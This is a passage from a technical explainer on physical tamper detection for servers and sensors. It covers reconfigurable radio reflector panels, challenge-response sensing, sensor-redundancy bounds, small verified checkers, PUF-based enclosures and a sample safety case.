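Each c is +1 or −1, depending on how its reflector is set. The terms n₁ to n₆₄ are the needle's effects on the echoes from the 64 reflectors, and n₀ is its effect on all the other echoes. An attacker with an exact replica of the case could measure every n, but without knowing how the reflectors are set, they could reliably cancel only n₀. The rest of the needle's effect would be unpredictable to them, with a typical size of √(|n₁|² + … + |n₆₄|²).

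The panel therefore helps only if much of the needle's effect passes through it. At frequencies where the reflectors work poorly, cancelling n₀ hides most of the needle's effect. This probably explains why the best result in the signal-injection experiment, in which the attacker could hide fewer than 10% of insertions, held only at some frequencies.

The panel also makes narrow radio bands more useful, because each new setting gives another measurement at the same frequencies. According to the study, this can reduce the bandwidth needed from several gigahertz to as little as 20 MHz. Without the panel, a 20 MHz band missed 77.2% of the needle positions. If each setting independently missed the same share, 10 settings would all miss a needle 7.5% of the time, and 20 settings would all miss it 0.6% of the time. Real settings share the same antennas and needle, so their misses are not fully independent.

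The setting has to stay secret until the measurement is over, and an attacker might try to work it out from the radio waves and respond. In *The Battle of Metasurfaces*, Staat, Paar and Kumar (2025) staged contests of this kind in an open office, giving each side a 256-reflector panel. In one contest, the defender used a panel to stop an outsider from detecting people's movements by radio. The outsider's detection rate was 45% without their own panel and 86% with it. A closed metal case is much harder to influence from outside, but random settings offer little protection against someone who can measure and respond faster than the settings change.

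### Challenges for other sensors

Digital signatures can't protect the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical signal. That conversion "fundamentally cannot be authenticated", according to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen's 2019 survey, *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*. A sensor that sends out its own signal can at least vary it and check that the echo varies with it.

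*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a scheme that switches the sensor's transmitter off at random moments. A genuine echo then fades in a known way, while an attacker's false signal continues until the attacker notices and stops it. In tests on a magnetic wheel-speed sensor at 10,000 samples a second, PyCRA reliably detected attackers who took at least 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 samples a second, it reliably detected those who took at least 100 to 200 microseconds.

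Repeating the challenge helps. If an attacker has a probability α of being exposed at each of K independent challenges, the probability of detection is

1 − (1 − α)^K

With α at 0.1%, 1,000 challenges detect the attacker 63% of the time. The team also proved that weakening the transmitted signal by a factor of β before the silence lengthens the attacker's reaction time by a factor of β².

PyCRA assumes that the attacker's equipment is slow. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) bypassed its check on a medical drop counter with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. A sensor that takes 10,000 samples a second records nothing in the 100 microseconds between samples, so an attacker who reacts within that gap can go undetected. PyCRA also assumes that nobody has altered the object being measured. In a tamper detector, that object is the case, so PyCRA can expose a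 forged echo but can't show that the case is intact.

A more recent design protects lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. The sensor in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) sends pulses in pairs and randomly varies both the gap between them and the ratio of their strengths. It accepts only returning pairs with the right gap and ratio. Distance weakens both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Varying the gap alone had failed because an attacker who floods the sensor with rapid pulses produces some pairs with the right gap by chance.

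In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the flood made every measurement fail without the new strength check, and 27% of measurements fail with it. The team applied the check afterwards to data recorded in two scans, and has not yet shown it working in real time. The design also needs other defences against an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses.

Randomising a lidar's pulses protects it better against some attacks than others. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes random pulses as an effective defence against false objects, because an attacker has to predict the pulses to place them. Flooding the sensor requires no prediction, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that existing randomisation doesn't stop floods from hiding pedestrians. An intrusion detector can raise an alarm whenever valid echoes disappear.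 An intruder then can't use a flood to enter unnoticed, but a flood when nobody is there causes a false alarm.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

With three gauges on one tank, the owner can use the middle reading. One false gauge can't push that reading outside the range of the two accurate ones, but if two gauges give the same false reading, it becomes the middle one.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi published the general rule for linear systems in 2014. If there is no noise, the owner can recover the true state despite false readings from s sensors only if, after removing any 2s sensors, the remaining ones would still determine that state.

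To see why, suppose that without some group of 2s sensors, the rest can't distinguish state A from state B. If the true state is A, the attacker makes half the group report what they would report in B. If it is B, the attacker makes the other half report what they would report in A. The readings are the same in both cases, so no program can tell which state is real. Conversely, if two states each match all but s of the readings, then all but at most 2s of the readings match both states. If those remaining sensors determine the state, the two states must be the same.

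If s gauges give false readings, finding the true level takes 2s + 1 gauges in total. Detecting that something is wrong takes only s + 1, because one correct gauge is enough to contradict the others. An intrusion detector can raise an alarm on the disagreement alone, so it needs only the smaller number. But if only one sensor carries information about some quantity, a false reading from it can go unnoticed.

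Here s is the number of sensors an attacker can falsify, and one attack can falsify every sensor that has the same weakness. Three gauges with the same software, or on the same unprotected network, may give no more protection than one. A float, a pressure sensor and an ultrasonic gauge on separate cables are harder to falsify together.

Shared causes can also make false responses more frequent. Suppose a server runs three detectors once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per check, and responds only when at least two agree. If the detectors are independent, the chance of a false response is about three in a trillion per check, or about one a year across a fleet of 10,000 servers. If heat triggers all three detectors together in one check in a billion, the fleet gets about 315 a year.

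### Small checkers and fixed rules

Proving that a large program is correct takes a great deal of work. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 10,000 lines of code and needed a proof of 200,000 lines that took 25 to 30 person-years. The paper's design limits the proof to a small checker. A complex program does the difficult analysis and gives the checker a certificate, which contains the evidence for its conclusion.

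One test of this design used a model car with lidar. The complex program removes the lidar points it judges to be snowflakes and passes the rest to the checker. In the full design, these points carry the sensor's signature, so the program can't invent any. The checker confirms that every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the lane, and that the gaps between them are small. If all three hold, any obstacle taller and wider than the gaps must be beyond the stopping distance.

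The checker has 32 lines of code, while the complex program has 2,162. The team proved the checker's code correct by hand and used an automatic solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. In a test that used confetti as snow, the checker let the car continue. When the team made the complex program wrongly discard points from thin obstacles, the checker rejected the certificate. The proof doesn't cover obstacles that fit between the points, and it assumes the lidar and brakes work.

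The method suits a water tank well. A learned program could discard gauge readings that waves had disturbed, and a short checker could confirm that enough signed readings remain and that the water balance holds. The method is less suited to the radio, because no small set of radio readings proves that a case contains no needle, whereas each lidar point is direct evidence of a clear line through the air. If the learned program could choose which frequencies to submit, it might leave out the ones that the needle affects.

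A fixed physical rule can also run beside a learned detector, so that either can raise the alarm. Even if the learned detector contains a backdoor, this design preserves the earlier proof that the tank's alarm sounds for every theft above 600 litres in an hour. The proof would fail if the learned detector could overrule the fixed rule to reduce false alarms.

The Boeing 777 uses a related arrangement. According to Jackson and colleagues, it runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747, and the simpler controller keeps the aircraft within known limits. They also mention monitors that warn when conditions fall outside those covered by earlier tests. Like the thermometer suggested earlier for the server case, such a monitor helps only if the engineers have chosen the right conditions to watch.

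Writing a second complex detector is a weaker safeguard. Jackson and colleagues note that another implementation adds less confidence than people often assume. For example, the forged readings that Erba and colleagues designed for one neural network also fooled two other kinds of neural network.

### Simple detectors compared with deep ones

A simple detector can make some proofs almost trivial. Principal component analysis finds a few broad patterns in normal data, and the detector removes them from each reading to leave a residual. Suppose the residual has length R and the alarm sounds when that length exceeds T. Removing the patterns never makes a change to the readings longer, so no change shorter than R − T can silence the alarm. If R is 0.5 and T is 0.3, an attacker has to change the readings by at least 0.2 to silence it. Proving a similar limit for a deep network requires a verifier,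 and the result may be much looser.

The method misses any change that follows the retained patterns, because such a change leaves no residual. The false data attacks on power grids go undetected for the same reason. If the detector keeps ten patterns, an attacker who controls every sensor has ten independent ways to change the readings unnoticed. An autoencoder also accepts whole families of false readings, but they are harder to identify.

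In the studies described earlier, the simple method was almost as accurate as neural networks, and attack readings in the training data harmed it far less than a sequence autoencoder. Those studies used few data sets, though, and a deep detector may catch intrusions that a simple one misses. An owner could start with the simple detector and add the deep one only if it catches more of the kinds of intrusion left out of its training data, without raising too many extra false alarms.

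### Making a missed intrusion less harmful

A server can also protect its secrets without first having to detect a break-in. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues built a cover from flexible circuit board containing a fine mesh of electrodes. Small manufacturing differences give each cover its own pattern of capacitances, and the server calculates its key from that pattern each time it starts. Damage to the cover changes the pattern, which changes the key.

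The team measured 115 covers and drilled into several. They estimate that a 0.3 mm hole destroys at least 80 bits of the key's randomness, too many to guess. Repairing the hole weakened this protection. After one repair, only 8 of the 128 measured values were wrong, which left about 28 bits to guess. A computer could do that quickly if the attacker could obtain the other values. A second measurement, of the total capacitances, still revealed the attack. The cover also worked from −20 to +60 °C, though the team tested only three at those temperatures.

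Such an enclosure has to correct small errors caused by noise, or its owner could lose the key. The same process can also correct some of the errors caused by an intruder's damage. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a code that is designed to limit this and obtains 100 bits of security from 306 bits of randomness. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculate that 128-bit security requires at least 459 measured cells in one practical scenario. That minimum depends on how much of the pattern the attacker can learn. Once the server is running, the key is in its memory, so the server still needs a detector.

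Encrypting and authenticating the connections between chips reduces what an intruder gains by touching a wire with a needle. However thin the needle is, the intruder cannot read the data on the wire, and the receiving chip rejects any altered data.

Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, in *SoK*, reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concluded that proper design and careful implementation would prevent most of them. The original Xbox, for example, sent a secret key across its board unencrypted because Microsoft wrongly assumed that amateurs couldn't read such a fast connection. The latest consoles encrypt and check much more, and have no known weakness to added chips.

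Harrison and colleagues recommend designing these protections first and using tamper detection for the attacks they can't stop. Cryptography can't protect a simple analog input or stop someone from smashing the board, and an intruder with enough resources may attack the inside of a chip. Researchers tend to test each tamper detector on its own set of attacks, which makes the results hard to compare.

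Before the radio records its reference, an inspector can compare photographs and X-rays of the board with those of a trusted one. This comparison can reveal added parts that the running detector would accept as normal. It covers only the board's condition at the time of inspection, and a trusted board may be hard to obtain.

### Several layers and graded responses

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way for rival countries to check that each other's data centres obey an agreement on AI without relying on any single seal or sensor. Devices on the network cables would record a cryptographic fingerprint of the data passing through, and inspectors could later demand a random sample of the original data and rerun the computation. Several small devices from different supply chains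 would cross-check the fingerprints. Guards, cameras, random inspections and tamper-evident seals would protect the equipment.

The design assumes that a cheating country wants to avoid being caught. If each violation independently has a 1% chance of being discovered, a country that commits 300 violations has a 95% chance of being caught at least once. Such a low chance of discovery is much less useful against a thief who needs to steal a key only once. Cankaya also notes that attackers could practise in secret on a replica.

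Seals and sensors sometimes fail without an attack, so the two sides would agree in advance on a series of steps for investigating anomalies. Each step would disclose more information, until they could attribute the anomaly to an error or to cheating. Cankaya leaves the details of this procedure open.

A single server can also respond in stages. It might first remove its keys from working memory and repeat the radio measurement with new panel settings. If the readings returned to normal, it could fetch the keys again from a protected store. If not, it would stay locked until someone inspected it. In a fleet of 10,000 servers with 864 false alarms a day, pausing one server for a minute per alarm would use 0.006% of the servers' total time. The owner could therefore set a much more sensitive threshold for pausing a server than for permanently destroying its keys. An attacker could still cause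 repeated pauses.

### A sample assurance argument

Engineers often write a safety case, a chain of claims, each backed by evidence, that together support a conclusion. For the radio-monitored server, the conclusion might be that if someone pushes a metal needle at least 0.3 mm thick into the running server, the server erases its keys before the intruder can read them. After completing the proof and the missing tests, an owner could support this conclusion as follows.

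| Step | Status | Evidence and remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The case was intact when the radio recorded its reference | Tested | Inspection by eye and X-ray, which could miss a small change |
| A needle raises the score above the threshold | Tested | 250 of 250 positions in one case, with 7 GHz of bandwidth; other conditions need their own trials |
| Other servers of the same model respond the same way | Assumed | One detected insertion in each of 29 randomly chosen servers would support 90% |
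| The intruder can't cancel the needle's effect | Assumed | The injection experiment gives partial support, if the panel's setting stays secret |
| The program raises an alarm whenever the score passes the threshold | Proved | A proof of a short program, which doesn't cover faults in the chip |
| The server erases its keys within a stated time | Tested | Repeated timing on the real hardware |
| The intruder needs longer than that to read a key | Assumed | The radio sweep alone can take a quarter of a second |
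| Nobody has altered the radio, processor or power supply | Assumed | Guards, inspections and software checks at start-up |

The proof can also bound how much false readings change the score. After calibration, the score is an average over 350 frequencies, each of which contributes at most 1/350. If a needle gives a score of 0.10 and the threshold is 0.04, an attacker has to alter at least 21 frequencies to prevent the alarm.

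The conclusion depends on all eight steps, so the chance that it is wrong is at most the sum of the chances that each step is wrong, even if the failures are related. Suppose the owner puts the doubt at 5% for each of the four assumed steps and 1% for each of the others. The total is 24%, so the conclusion is at least 76% likely to hold. Removing all doubt about the program would raise this minimum to only 77%, while halving the doubt about each assumption would raise it to 86%.

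Encrypted connections between the chips would give the owner a second argument, one that doesn't require the radio to detect the needle. Both arguments would still fail if someone had altered the processor.
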